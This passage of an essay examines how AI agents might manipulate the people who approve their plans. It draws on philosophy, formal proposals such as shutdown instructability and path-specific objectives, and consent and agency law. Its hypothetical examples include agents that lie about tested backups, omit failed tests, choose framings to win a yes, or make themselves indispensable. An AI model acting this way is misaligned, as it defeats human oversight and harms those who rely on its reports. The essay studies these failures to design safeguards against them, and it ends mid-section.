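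The table mostly leaves out agenda control too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules require her to agree, so the man gets his bed by changing her situation and not her beliefs. Some philosophers reserve the word "manipulation" for what he did to the officer, whose beliefs he did change. If a rule about approval covered only that kind of influence, an agenda-setter could still lead fully informed voters to a result they all dislike without breaking the rule, because their beliefs about the options would all be true.

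### Manipulative requests and manipulated answers

Most of these accounts define manipulation by what the manipulator does, whereas a rule about approval has to determine whether the answer should count. An agent may flatter a manager who notices the flattery, ignores it and approves the plan on its merits. The agent acted manipulatively, but discarding the manager's approval would achieve nothing.

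*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) proposes a separate definition of being manipulated, under which a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Its example is Shakespeare's Othello, whom Iago tricks into believing that his wife has been unfaithful. Even if the belief were true, Othello could still complain about how he came to hold it. By the same reasoning, people can be manipulated into approving a good plan.

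It is less obvious what should follow. If the plan is good and reversible, the manager might prefer to keep it and deal with the agent separately. But if manipulated answers stand whenever the plan turns out well, the agent loses nothing by manipulating her. If the plan hasn't yet gone ahead, a practical compromise would be to ask her again once she knows what happened.

### Working definitions in research and law

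Researchers and legislators have to define manipulation before philosophers agree on what it is. Akbulut and colleagues base their definition on a person's capacity to reason, and treat manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal and offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which succeed only if they hold up under the other person's scrutiny. A manipulator deliberately avoids that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

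The researchers also distinguish two kinds of harm. Manipulation always does "process harm", because it disrespects the person's ability to decide for herself. It does "outcome harm" only if it succeeds and the change is bad for her. Developers can therefore look for manipulative behaviour before a model has caused any outcome harm.

The definition covers lies and flattery, and it covers a true story if the agent uses it to exploit a bias. It doesn't cover sound arguments or, because it requires a deliberate act, converting someone without planning to. Selecting facts is a borderline case. In the experiment, even the control group's cards and the version of the model told not to deceive were one-sided, so the researchers measured what manipulative tactics add to one-sided selection, not the effect of one-sided selection alone.

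The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) lists "Influence and manipulation" among the risks from malicious use, alongside cyberattacks and AI-generated crime. It classes loss of control as a risk from malfunctions, and threats to human autonomy as a systemic risk. These categories work well for a fraudster who uses a chatbot to manipulate strangers, but fit less neatly when an agent manipulates its own approver without being asked to. That case involves manipulation without a malicious user, and the harm is that people lose control. The unplanned conversion is more naturally a question of autonomy.

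Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act is much narrower, as one would expect of an outright ban. In the version that the EU adopted in 2024, it prohibits an AI system if all of these are true:

- the system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
- the aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
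- they consequently make a decision that they would not otherwise have made;
- the decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The harm may fall on a third party, so the ban could cover an agent that deceives a manager into approving a plan that seriously injures her customers, even if she isn't harmed herself. But it doesn't cover a lie that wins approval for something harmless or only slightly harmful. It also doesn't cover the sound argument, which doesn't impair anyone's ability to decide, or the choir member's conversion, which involved no manipulative technique. Whether it covers selected facts, flattery and the vivid story depends on what counts as "manipulative" or "deceptive", which the Act doesn't define.

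Akbulut and colleagues use a lower threshold for harm than the Act does. Inflicting significant harm on their participants would have been unethical, and they note that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm for society.

The word "purposefully" is also a problem if an agent has learned a manipulative technique in training without anyone intending it. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, counts influence with no identifiable human intention behind it among the new problems such systems create. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several responses. One could drop the requirement of intention, or keep it and conclude that such systems don't manipulate anyone. One could also say that they manipulate in a looser sense, or blame designers who took too little care to prevent it. Dropping the intention requirement seems best for an approval rule, because the manager's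 answer is no better informed when nobody meant to mislead her.

### Whether counsel and manipulation are the same act

A more radical doubt is that "counsel" and "manipulation" may be the same act, which people call counsel if they like the result and manipulation if they don't. A good teacher and a cult recruiter both want their listener to believe something. Both may be sincere, and they both watch for doubts and adjust their explanations to overcome them. The listener's goals can't always settle whether the teacher or the recruiter is helping her, because a conversation can change those goals, as the religious user's did, and even plain facts can change what people want.

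The problem is harder when an agent predicts people well. Suppose it correctly predicts that the manager will approve the plan if she hears the benefits first and refuse if she hears the risks first. Both orders are honest, but the agent has to use one of them, so in choosing the order it in effect chooses her answer.

Not every choice is equally acceptable just because some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded underground train who is on his way to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, an agent can't avoid influencing the manager, but it can avoid choosing the order because of the answer it will produce. It could use a fixed order for every request, or let her choose the order.

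Others reply that some cases are clear even if the border between manipulation and honest persuasion is vague. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter by the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, reviews the existing definitions and suggests that perhaps no definition can capture manipulation. Cohen himself thinks influences lie on a continuum, according to how many typical features of manipulation they have and how strongly they have them. On that view, the untested backups are still a clear case of manipulation, and a full and balanced report is a clear case of honest persuasion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate.

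Lies and threats are clear cases of manipulation, so the distinction between manipulation and honest persuasion is real. But it is less reassuring when an AI agent selects whatever wins approval. Most people don't search systematically for the most effective influence that a rule still permits. Such an agent would, and its search would lead it away from clear manipulation and towards borderline cases. It might not become much less persuasive as a result, since manipulative instructions made little difference to how successfully Akbulut and colleagues' model changed people's views on policy. A ban on clear manipulation is worth having because it protects people from lies and threats, but it may hardly reduce how often an agent can get approval for a harmful plan.

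The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying what people object to about an influence and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. For example, someone reviewing an AI agent's request for permission could check whether the agent said anything false, left out a failed test or asked again after a refusal, without deciding whether any of this was manipulation.

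Breakey offers a more general "sunlight test", which an influence fails if it can work only without the other person's understanding and consent. The lie about the backups and the list that leaves out the failed test both fail. The sound argument passes, since the manager could learn why the agent chose it and still find it convincing. But the test is weaker against open manipulation. The baby advertisements worked on the marketing expert even though she understood them.

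## Attempts to define non-manipulative influence mathematically

None of the philosophical accounts covered the choir member's unplanned conversion. Some AI researchers have instead tried to define acceptable influence with formulas. These can cover such cases, and developers could in principle train an agent to satisfy them.

The proposals all deal with the same chain of cause and effect:

agent's message → approver's beliefs and values → approver's answer → agent's action → outcome

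Many attempts to define non-manipulative influence mathematically need a baseline, meaning the situation without the AI's influence. Choosing this baseline is difficult because nobody's beliefs and values develop free of influence.

### What she would value if the AI did nothing

The simplest baseline is inaction. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Max Harms proposed scoring an AI's policy (its rule for how to act in every situation) roughly as follows:

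score = empowerment × similarity

Empowerment measures how much more the person can shape the world to her values through her actions than she could have if the AI had done nothing. Similarity compares the values she is likely to have under the AI's policy with those she would have had if the AI had done nothing. Similarity is 1 if the two sets of values are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge. An AI that made her very powerful but changed what she wanted would score badly.

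Harms offered this only as a stopgap, because it penalises good changes along with bad ones. Byrnes notes in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that Harms himself complained it would discourage an AI from talking to someone about the history of philosophy. Byrnes adds that even plain facts can change what a person wants.

Inaction isn't always a neutral baseline either. Suppose a cult recruiter would change the approver's values if the AI did nothing. The baseline is then the values she would hold after being recruited, so an AI that protects her is penalized for keeping her from them. Harms has suggested comparing her values only with those she would hold if the AI paused for a moment. That would let the AI protect her, but a slow drift in her values would bring very little penalty on any one day.

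The other half of the formula, which measured power as a difference between two expected values, had a worse flaw. Harms later realised that an agent could score well by making the world terrible by most people's standards. He has withdrawn the formula and now treats it as a cautionary tale.

### What she would conclude after ideal reflection

A second possible baseline is what the person would conclude if she could think for as long as she liked in good conditions. The AI counsels her if it moves her towards that conclusion and manipulates her if it moves her away from it. Under this definition, the AI can give her useful facts and teach her philosophy without manipulating her.

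The definition also allows lies. If the manager would have approved the new computer system after ideal reflection, the false claim about the backups counts as counsel because it moved her toward approval. The definition depends only on the conclusion she reaches, so it doesn't account for what people usually object to in a lie.

Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but doubts that the conclusion a person would reach with unlimited time is well defined. Someone with unlimited time might go mad, and some people might never reach true beliefs. An AI guided by this baseline might also resist correction, since it could ignore what a person says now and act on what it predicts she would eventually say. Byrnes has no idea how to train an AI to have such an abstract goal.

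One reply to Byrnes suggests a less demanding test, based on a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A change of opinion is legitimate if the person would now defer to the opinion she will have afterwards. In symbols, for any claim A and probability r:

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) = r) = r

A manager would defer to the opinion she will hold tomorrow if she reads the test results before then, but not if she has been drinking. This deference test also explains why many people refuse heroin even though they expect they would want more after trying it.

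The judge in the prosecutor's example passes this test because she knows how he designed the investigation and can therefore trust that her later estimate of 50% will be correct. If he secretly runs the investigation twice, she fails it, because someone who knew about the second run would estimate 39% where she estimates 50%. The test therefore rules out hidden selection of evidence but permits open selection, which was all the prosecutor needed. According to the reply, what makes a change legitimate also remains a big question.

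### Whose values should judge the result

If an AI can change a person's values, someone has to decide which set of values it should try to satisfy. Suppose an AI could convert the lonely user from the earlier example to a religion, and that each result has these scores by his present values and by the values he would acquire.

| | By his present values | By the values he would acquire |
|---|---|---|
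| AI leaves his values alone | 5 | 2 |
| AI converts him | 1 | 9 |

If the AI maximises the user's satisfaction by whatever values he ends up with, it converts him, because he would then get 9 instead of the 5 he would get by keeping his present values. If it uses his present values, it leaves him alone. But the same rule would stop a teacher from bringing a bored teenager to love music, if the teenager sees no value in that now. Requiring both the present and the later values to favour the change would stop the teacher too.

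In 2024, Micah Carroll and co-authors modeled an AI whose actions can change the preferences it is meant to serve. They compared eight definitions of what the AI should aim for and found that each either risked encouraging influence that people wouldn't want or made the AI too cautious. The same tradeoff applies to any approval rule that counts a person's later satisfaction as evidence that she was right to say yes.

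### An average over many possible futures

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has sketched a way to avoid relying on any single future self. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) mainly discusses how to make an AI report facts it knows but people cannot see, such as whether someone has tampered with a security camera. An appendix considers subtle manipulation, which the paper's methods probably could not make an AI report. The AI could say that a person is alive and fed, but its answers would not let her distinguish random events from a clever plan that works on her for reasons she doesn't understand.

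The appendix imagines a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes herself to making them. She can look back over those years and find nothing wrong. But before watching, she would have been indifferent between this advertisement and many others, and almost all of her possible future selves who watched one of the others would dislike a world full of paperclips.

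ARC proposes letting all of these possible people judge the outcome. Suppose there are 1,000 advertisements that look equally harmless to her. After 999 of them she would rate the paperclip world at −10, and after the marketer's she would rate it at +100. An AI that asks only the person who saw the marketer's advertisement gets +100. An AI that averages over all 1,000 gets about −9.9 and keeps her from seeing the marketer's advertisement. Nobody has to understand how that advertisement works. The method relies on such manipulation being rare unless someone is carefully choosing what she sees.

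The quality of an average depends on which futures it covers. Christiano and colleagues give the example of people who slowly go mad in almost any atmosphere except the normal one. If the AI averaged over many possible atmospheres, it would treat madness as the proper result of reflection. The researchers would therefore favour conditions like those people are adapted to, rather than whatever happens by default, because the default may already include other manipulators.

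The answer can also depend on how possible futures are weighted. One reply to Byrnes imagines a single experience that would make someone care more about cats, and no equivalent experience for dogs. If the futures with and without that experience get equal weight, the person's values should move halfway towards those they would have after it. The person's present values don't determine which weights are correct.

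ARC also wants to separate the person who judges a future from the people living in it, so that making those people easy to please doesn't improve the score. Decoupled approval applies a similar separation to training. Christiano and colleagues call ARC's whole approach their best guess and say that formalizing it will take much more work. The approach would also require an AI to answer questions about what people would have thought in worlds that never happened.

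### Removing the reason to persuade

All these baselines measure what has happened to the person. Another approach changes the agent's incentives so that it has no reason to influence her.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the example of a person standing on a riverside path. An agent can take a long way round for a small reward, or push the person into the river and use the short path. An ordinary agent would push the person. The researchers label the person's position "delicate" and have the agent plan as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Pushing then brings no benefit in the agent's calculations, so it goes the long way. A person's preferences can also be labelled delicate.

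In the three-plan example, the agent maximised the chance of a yes multiplied by the plan's value. The table compares that objective with two ways of removing the agent's incentive to persuade.

| What the agent counts | S (safe) | D (doubtful) | H (harmful) | Agent proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual chance of a yes with its own description | 0.99 | 2.40 | 6.00 | H |
| Full worth of the plan, whether the answer is yes or no | 1 | 3 | 10 | H |
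| Chance of a yes with a neutral description | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | S |

The second row resembles an older idea called utility indifference, which compensates an agent for being told to stop. The agent gains nothing by persuading the approver and loses nothing if she refuses, so it proposes H every time and she has to catch it. The third row removes only the effect of the agent's wording. The choice of plan still affects the expected answer, so the approver's likely refusal of H still deters the agent from proposing it. However, someone has to estimate how likely she would be to approve each plan if it were described neutrally, and the agent will exploit any overestimate.

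Even with good estimates, removing the incentive to persuade doesn't remove the influence. An agent with no interest in the approver's beliefs may still change them by accident, as in the unplanned conversion, and it has no reason to inform her. Carey and Everitt point out this failure to inform in causal indifference, a related method that makes an agent prepare both for being told to stop and for not being told, while ignoring its own effect on which happens. Such an agent keeps itself able to stop, but may leave the person without the information she needs to decide when to stop it.

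The agent can also take advantage of a delicate state that it didn't cause. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, an agent that would never deliberately wear down an approver might still send its request when she happens to be tired.

### Conditions on the agent and the person together

Carey and Everitt take a different approach and define when a person is really in control of whether an AI system continues. Their "shutdown instructability" has three conditions:

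- Obedience: if the person tells the system to stop, it stops, along with any other agents it has created.
- Vigilance: the person tells it to stop whenever, given what she knows, she should expect continuing to be worse for her than stopping.
- Caution: stopping leaves her no worse off, on average, than a neutral level set at 0.

Let U be how good the outcome is for her, and U_stop how good it would be if the system stopped. Carey and Everitt prove that the three conditions together guarantee

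E[U] ≥ E[U_stop] ≥ 0,

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Whenever she should expect continuing to be worse than stopping, vigilance means that she says stop, and obedience means that the system does. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping, so she cannot lose on average by having the system available. Caution supplies the second inequality. The same reasoning applies to an approval rule if a refusal takes the place of the instruction to stop.

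Safety depends mostly on the person's vigilance, because obedience and caution constrain the system but don't help if she fails to say stop when she should. She can be vigilant without knowing much, for example by always saying stop, but then the system is useless. With better information, she can be vigilant and still let good plans through.

The judge in the prosecutor's example is vigilant. After an incriminating result, she expects a conviction to be no worse than an acquittal, so she has no need to refuse. If acquittal counts as the neutral level, all three conditions and the guarantee hold, even though half of the people she convicts are innocent. Carey and Everitt write that a system meeting the conditions cannot avoid shutdown by using threats, deception or withheld information. The claim about withheld information needs qualifying, because vigilance requires only that the person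 respond correctly to what she knows, and the prosecutor has chosen what the judge will know.

The definition permits other manipulation if the system's benefits outweigh it. In Carey and Everitt's example, a system cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue because she is better off overall.

To verify vigilance, a developer would have to know what is truly good for the person. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that anyone who knew this could build an AI to pursue it, and would have much less need for the person's instructions. They also require vigilance with certainty, so if an approver leaves even one request in twenty unread, the proof guarantees nothing in her case. The definition is still useful for identifying which of the three conditions an approval step fails to meet.

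### If she changed her mind

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed testing a person's control over an AI agent by asking what would happen if the person wanted something else. An agent is "non-obstructive" if, for each set of values the person might have had, they would be at least as well off with the agent running as with it shut down.

Carey and Everitt use this to explain why guessing someone's wishes correctly isn't the same as leaving her in control. In their chatbot example, one policy manipulates the user's instruction and then does the reverse of what she says. It still shuts down when she would want it to, because it has inferred whether she likes the conversation. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, this policy would be worth −1 to her, compared with 0 for shutting down. A policy that followed her instruction without manipulating it would still be no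 worse for her than shutting down.

One theorem is that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of mind that leaves the person vigilant. This condition excludes the important case in which someone comes to like an agent and stops checking what it does. A persuasive agent has a strong incentive to cause this.

Non-obstruction also fails to protect the manager from an agent that makes itself indispensable. Suppose an agent has half-finished moving a company's records. Stopping now would be worth −50 to her, and letting it finish −20. The agent passes the test because −20 is better than −50, although she would have been better off at 0 if it had never started. A bad fallback gave Romer and Rosenthal's officials their power over voters in the same way. Carey and Everitt's caution condition rules out this case by requiring that stopping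 be worth at least 0 on average. Definitions based on the approver's beliefs and values would miss the problem, because the agent has changed only her alternatives.

### Truthfulness ahead of the task

A developer could avoid defining manipulation in general by ranking a narrower duty above the agent's task. In 2025, Aran Nayebi proposed such a scheme, which gives an agent five separate goals in strict order: deferring to people, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and, last, doing its task. The goals are weighted so that no amount of success at the task can make up for violating a higher goal. Nayebi proves that such an agent remains correctable in a formal game in which a person may switch it off, and that small errors in learning the goals lead to only a limited chance of violations.

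In the example of the three plans, the agent can gain at most 10. If the penalty for a lie were 100, the agent would never lie to get H approved, however well the lie worked. A single penalty for lying, added to the agent's other rewards, would be less reliable because the reward for a large enough task could outweigh it.

Like the prosecutor, an agent can persuade without lying. If an approver thinks H has a 5% chance of being acceptable and approves it once that chance reaches 50%, selective evidence can raise H's chance of approval to 10%, just above the 9.5% at which the agent prefers H to S. Truthfulness alone therefore doesn't protect her enough, though it keeps H's chance of approval within p/t (5%/50% here) if she knows how the agent selects its evidence. The remaining protection would have to come from deference and limits on side effects.

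### Byrnes's argument that no definition will hold

Steven Byrnes studies how to make a future AI safe if its motivations work somewhat like a human brain's. On 11 May 2026 Byrnes published an argument that manipulation may have no exact definition that would help. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People ordinarily think of free will as something with no earlier cause. They say that Bob manipulated Ahmed if they trace Ahmed's action back to Bob's free will instead of Ahmed's own.
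2. Nobody's will is uncaused. Even a person's deepest desires come from her biology, her surroundings and other people.
3. A very capable AI will come to use concepts that fit the world as it is. The better it can predict a person, the less sense it will make to ask whether a choice was really hers.
4. A wish not to manipulate people, in the ordinary sense, will therefore not restrain such an AI.

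Byrnes compares the AI's view of people with a programmer's view of a user interface. The programmer considers only how the software will respond to a change, not whether it is expressing its own will. He also notes that people who become good at influencing others rarely give it up. They call it inspiration or leadership, and write books on how to win friends. An AI with some goal of its own could likewise gradually shift a society's norms towards that goal, while regarding all of this as helpful advice.

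The first premise matters less than it seems to. One reply defines deception without mentioning free will: A tells B something false or incomplete, predictably giving B a false belief, and B acts on it in a way that serves A. Byrnes answers that he discussed free will only to show that a definition might not exist. The main support for his conclusion is his review of attempts to find one, including several of the proposals above.

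The step from the third premise to the fourth is the weakest. An AI that stops believing in uncaused choices can still tell whether a statement is false or it has left out a failed test, so a rule against false statements and such omissions doesn't depend on the confused idea. Byrnes's argument is much stronger against a general instruction not to manipulate people, because an AI could satisfy that instruction by reclassifying what it does. He is also writing about a hypothetical system with its own goals, and declines to say whether the argument applies to language models.

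### The dilemma about explaining things

One proposal Byrnes rejects is an AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting. It would provide relevant information without aiming at any particular result, much like the agent with a path-specific objective. He agrees that the proposal captures ordinary ideas of what counts as manipulation quite well.

But he thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover surprising truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. A good teacher notices where a student is confused and keeps trying new explanations until she understands. An AI indifferent to what she ended up believing would have no reason to do this, and its explanations of anything difficult would be useless. An AI that does care chooses its words for their effect on her beliefs, and her beliefs affect what she wants.

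A person approving an agent's complicated plan faces the same problem. She wants the agent to work hard to make her understand the risks, but an agent capable of that can probably also work out how to make her feel comfortable with them.

### Replies to Byrnes

Harms replied that changing someone's plans differs from changing her basic values. He was once driving home when an accident closed the road, so he took a detour. The news changed his plan, but he still wanted to get home. By this standard, an AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, but shouldn't change how much she cares about pigs by telling her harrowing stories about them. Byrnes accepted that he may have overstated his objection to comparing values with inaction, but he still doesn't know how to give a brain-like AI a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction.

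The distinction makes it easier to allow useful facts, but it gives an approver little protection. The lie about the backups changes only the manager's plan, not her basic values. Most dishonest requests for approval probably work this way, since misleading someone about a plan is easier than changing what she cares about. A rule that protects her values therefore needs another rule to protect her beliefs about the facts.

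Another reply is to let people judge the borderline cases themselves. The user tells the AI not to do anything she would consider manipulative, and to report anything that comes close. For example, an AI that favors pink ponies might report that it keeps describing futures in ways that make ponies sound appealing, and the user could then tell it to stop.

The instruction would work well with an AI that sincerely wanted to follow it. If the AI wants ponies more than it wants to follow the instruction, it can look for influence that she won't object to once it has affected her, or steer her away from asking. As Byrnes observes, a brainwashed person would be very happy to have been brainwashed. Her judgement is therefore most reliable if she gives it before the AI influences her. The AI can also influence her answer when she is asked to approve its methods of persuasion. This is still somewhat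 safer than asking her about each plan, because she can decide on general methods before she knows which plan they will favour.

A third suggestion is to forbid the AI from trying to influence people's beliefs except in listed ways. For example, it could answer someone's factual question without considering what she will do with the answer. If it thought she was about to make a mistake, it could leave an open note giving its reasons, but it could not slant its answer to get her to decide better. The proposer accepts that this would make the AI less helpful in some cases.

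A related proposal, which addresses the dilemma most directly, is that the AI would try to make people understand the evidence and arguments but not try to make them accept the conclusion. A teacher can work hard to ensure that a student can explain an argument and still not mind if she rejects it. This is harder when the teacher is sure of being right. One commenter notes that religious believers and conspiracy theorists also want others to understand, and may take any disagreement as proof that the other person hasn't understood.

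For approvals, others can at least check whether the person understands what she is approving. Before the manager decides, someone independent of the agent could ask her what the plan would do, which tests failed and what would happen if she refused. The agent's reward would depend on whether her answers were correct, not on whether she approved. An agent that had left out the failed test would then receive less reward. The questioner would still need to know which questions to ask, but wouldn't need a definition of manipulation.

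## When a yes counts as consent or ratification

Asking a manager to explain a plan before she approves it is similar to how doctors should check that patients understand an operation before performing it. Under existing ethical and legal rules, some yeses don't count, even when the person knew they were agreeing to something and faced no threat. An approval requirement could use the same rules. If a defective yes authorised nothing, an agent would gain little by obtaining one, as long as someone noticed the defect before the agent acted.

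### What a patient has to know

Most accounts of informed consent have four elements. The doctor tells the patient the relevant facts (disclosure), the patient grasps them (understanding), nobody else controls her choice (voluntariness), and she is able to make the decision (capacity). Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person has capacity if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision, even if the decision is unwise.

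Disclosure can fail without a lie, as in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015. Nadine Montgomery was pregnant and had diabetes. Her obstetrician knew that diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck during birth, but didn't mention it, partly because she thought women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen left Montgomery's son with cerebral palsy. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The judges added that doctors don't meet this duty by giving patients technical detail they can't follow and having them sign a form.

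By that standard, an agent would have to tell the manager about a failed test because she would probably refuse if she knew about it.

However, the remedy is weaker than the standard. In English law, a patient who understood in broad terms what an operation involved has still consented to it even if the doctor hid a risk, though she can sue for negligence. Having to pay compensation may deter a hospital, but it won't deter an AI agent unless the agent's objective reflects the cost or the company that pays decides to change the agent.

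### Which deceptions cancel consent

Criminal law has traditionally held that deception cancels consent when it concerns what someone is agreeing to, but not when it concerns why she should agree. On this view, a manager who thinks she is letting an AI agent copy records hasn't consented to their deletion. If she knows that the agent will delete them, but wrongly believes it has tested the backups, her consent to the deletion still counts.

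The philosopher Tom Dougherty rejects this distinction for sexual consent in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013). He argues that deceiving someone about a "deal-breaker", a fact that would have led her to refuse, cancels her consent however trivial the fact may seem to others, because people decide for themselves what they allow. So someone who is unwilling to sleep with a married man hasn't consented to sleep with a married man who says he is single. By the same reasoning, the manager's approval wouldn't count if she would have refused to delete the records without tested backups.

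In *Lies, Control, and Consent* (2018), Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum object that Dougherty's explanation has very implausible consequences. If consent never extends to an encounter that involves a deal-breaker, then consent fails even when nobody has lied and both people are honestly mistaken. They agree with him that deception invalidates sexual consent, but they attribute this to the deceptive disclosure rather than the deceived person's lack of understanding. In *Permissible Secrets* (2018), Hugh Lazenby and Iason Gabriel defend a narrower right to deal-breaking information. They think a person has this right only if her partner knows the information, or is to blame for not knowing it, and should realise that it matters to her. Even then, he may withhold it if his interest in privacy is strong enough.

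On all these accounts, it is wrong for an agent to lie about a failed test, since a test result is not private. The accounts differ when the agent honestly passes on a mistaken report. The manager should be able to withdraw her approval in that case too, because the plan is just as dangerous whoever is to blame.

A rule against hiding deal-breakers still has two gaps. An agent might leave out a dozen small problems that together would have changed the manager's answer, though none would have alone. It might also influence her for so long that she no longer minds what she once would have refused, so the agent has no deal-breaker to hide when she says yes.

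### Misrepresentation

Contract law gives more protection to people who agree because they were misled. Under the American Restatement (Second) of Contracts, someone can usually cancel a contract if a fraudulent or material misrepresentation led her to agree and she was justified in relying on it. Even an honest misstatement is enough if it is material, so nobody has to prove what an AI system "believed" when it made one.

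True statements can also misrepresent. If the agent lists nine tests the new system passed and falsely implies there were no others, the list is a half-truth. Complete silence is harder to challenge, because two parties bargaining at arm's length can often keep what they know to themselves. The duty to disclose is much stronger in a relationship of trust.

A person who relied on a false statement doesn't lose her claim just because she could have checked the statement. In the English case *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor exaggerated the income of his practice to a man who was buying his house and joining the business. The buyer could have examined the papers but didn't, and the Court of Appeal still let him withdraw. This rule helps approvers, because people in experiments on AI persuasion were poor at noticing false claims. But a misrepresentation normally makes a contract voidable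 rather than void, so the contract stands until the deceived person cancels it. If an agent has already deleted records with her approval, cancelling the approval won't restore them.

### Undue influence and independent advice

Contract law still needs a false or misleading statement. The English doctrine of presumed undue influence doesn't. According to the House of Lords in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), a person challenging a transaction normally has to prove two things:

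- she placed trust and confidence in the other party;
- the transaction calls for an explanation, because ordinary motives don't readily account for it.

The other party must then produce evidence that she decided freely. For some relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, the court presumes that the influence existed, so she has to show only that the transaction is suspicious. Ordinary presents and fees don't count as suspicious. The judge never has to identify the sentence that manipulated her or choose between rival accounts of manipulation.

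A court can set aside a gift even when the recipient had good intentions. In *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), an elderly man gave almost £300,000, most of his liquid assets, to a neighbour who had been looking after him. The Court of Appeal set the gift aside and explained that the presumption of undue influence would apply even if her conduct had been beyond reproach.

An older case is closer to slow influence by an AI. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined a religious sisterhood, took a vow of poverty and gave it her property. Its rules required her to obey the superior and forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. The judges found no deception and no pressure beyond the vows and rules themselves, but the presumption of undue influence still applied. She lost only because she waited about six years after leaving to sue.

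Independent advice is often the best evidence that someone decided freely. *Etridge* concerned wives who had mortgaged their homes to support their husbands' businesses. The judges said a solicitor should meet the wife without her husband, explain the documents and the risks in plain language, and make clear that she has a choice. They also recognised that advice may not be enough, because someone can understand a transaction fully and still be under another person's influence.

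An approval rule could work the same way. If a manager relies on an agent every day and it asks her for something unusually large, its operator would have to show that she decided freely, for example by proving that she had advice from someone the agent hadn't briefed. The weak point is that the rule would apply only when a transaction looks suspicious. An agent that asks for a hundred small permissions may never make a request that calls for an explanation, even if those permissions together give it control of the company's records.

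### Ratification needs knowledge of the facts

A principal must normally know the material facts before she can ratify an act, but under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, her ratification still binds her if she knew that she lacked some of those facts and went ahead anyway. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc*, a federal appeals opinion, Ikuta (2018) gives the example of a principal who knows that a chandelier came from an old building. If he ratifies the purchase without inspecting the chandelier, he takes the risk that it needs expensive rewiring.

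The case concerned unlawful text messages that advertised loans. A marketing company had hired the sender and knew that it might use texts, but there was no evidence that the company knew the texts were illegal. Ikuta held that the company hadn't ratified them, because knowing about a common form of marketing would not lead a reasonable person to investigate. An approver is in a worse position if she has seen a warning sign. If a request ends with a note that mentions "further test results", the note might shift the risk to her, even if she never sees the results.

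Accepting a benefit afterwards doesn't always amount to approval. DeMott describes a lawyer who settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The court held that this didn't clearly ratify the settlement, because nothing the client signed suggested that it would. Similarly, a manager may keep using a system that an agent changed without permission only because there is no other system to use.

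The rules put more of the burden on the agent when it asks the principal to excuse disloyalty, such as profiting at her expense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires the agent to act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose every material fact that it knows or should know would affect her judgement. An agent that gets her consent by disclosing only some of those facts breaks this rule. Her consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of act to be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship, so she can't excuse all future disloyalty at once.

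### Fully informed and uncoerced votes

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, applies a similar idea to shareholders. In *Corwin v. KKR* (2015), shareholders challenged the sale of a finance company to KKR, the investment firm whose affiliate managed it. The Delaware Supreme Court held that judges should defer to such a deal if a "fully informed, uncoerced" majority of disinterested shareholders (those without a conflicting stake) has approved it. After such a vote, a challenger can win only by showing waste, meaning terms so bad that no reasonable person would accept them.

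Delaware courts enforce both conditions. In *Morrison v. Berry* (2018), the state's Supreme Court denied a company this protection because it had given shareholders only a partial account of its founder's dealings with the buyer. In a 2017 case about Saba Software, shareholders had to choose between a low offer and keeping shares that had become very hard to sell. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, let their lawsuit proceed because the vote might have been coerced. A court can therefore question a yes given to escape a bad status quo, a protection that the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's budget referendums lacked.

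*Corwin* doesn't apply when a controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest. That limit applied to Tesla when it asked its shareholders twice to approve the same pay plan.

### Tesla's second vote

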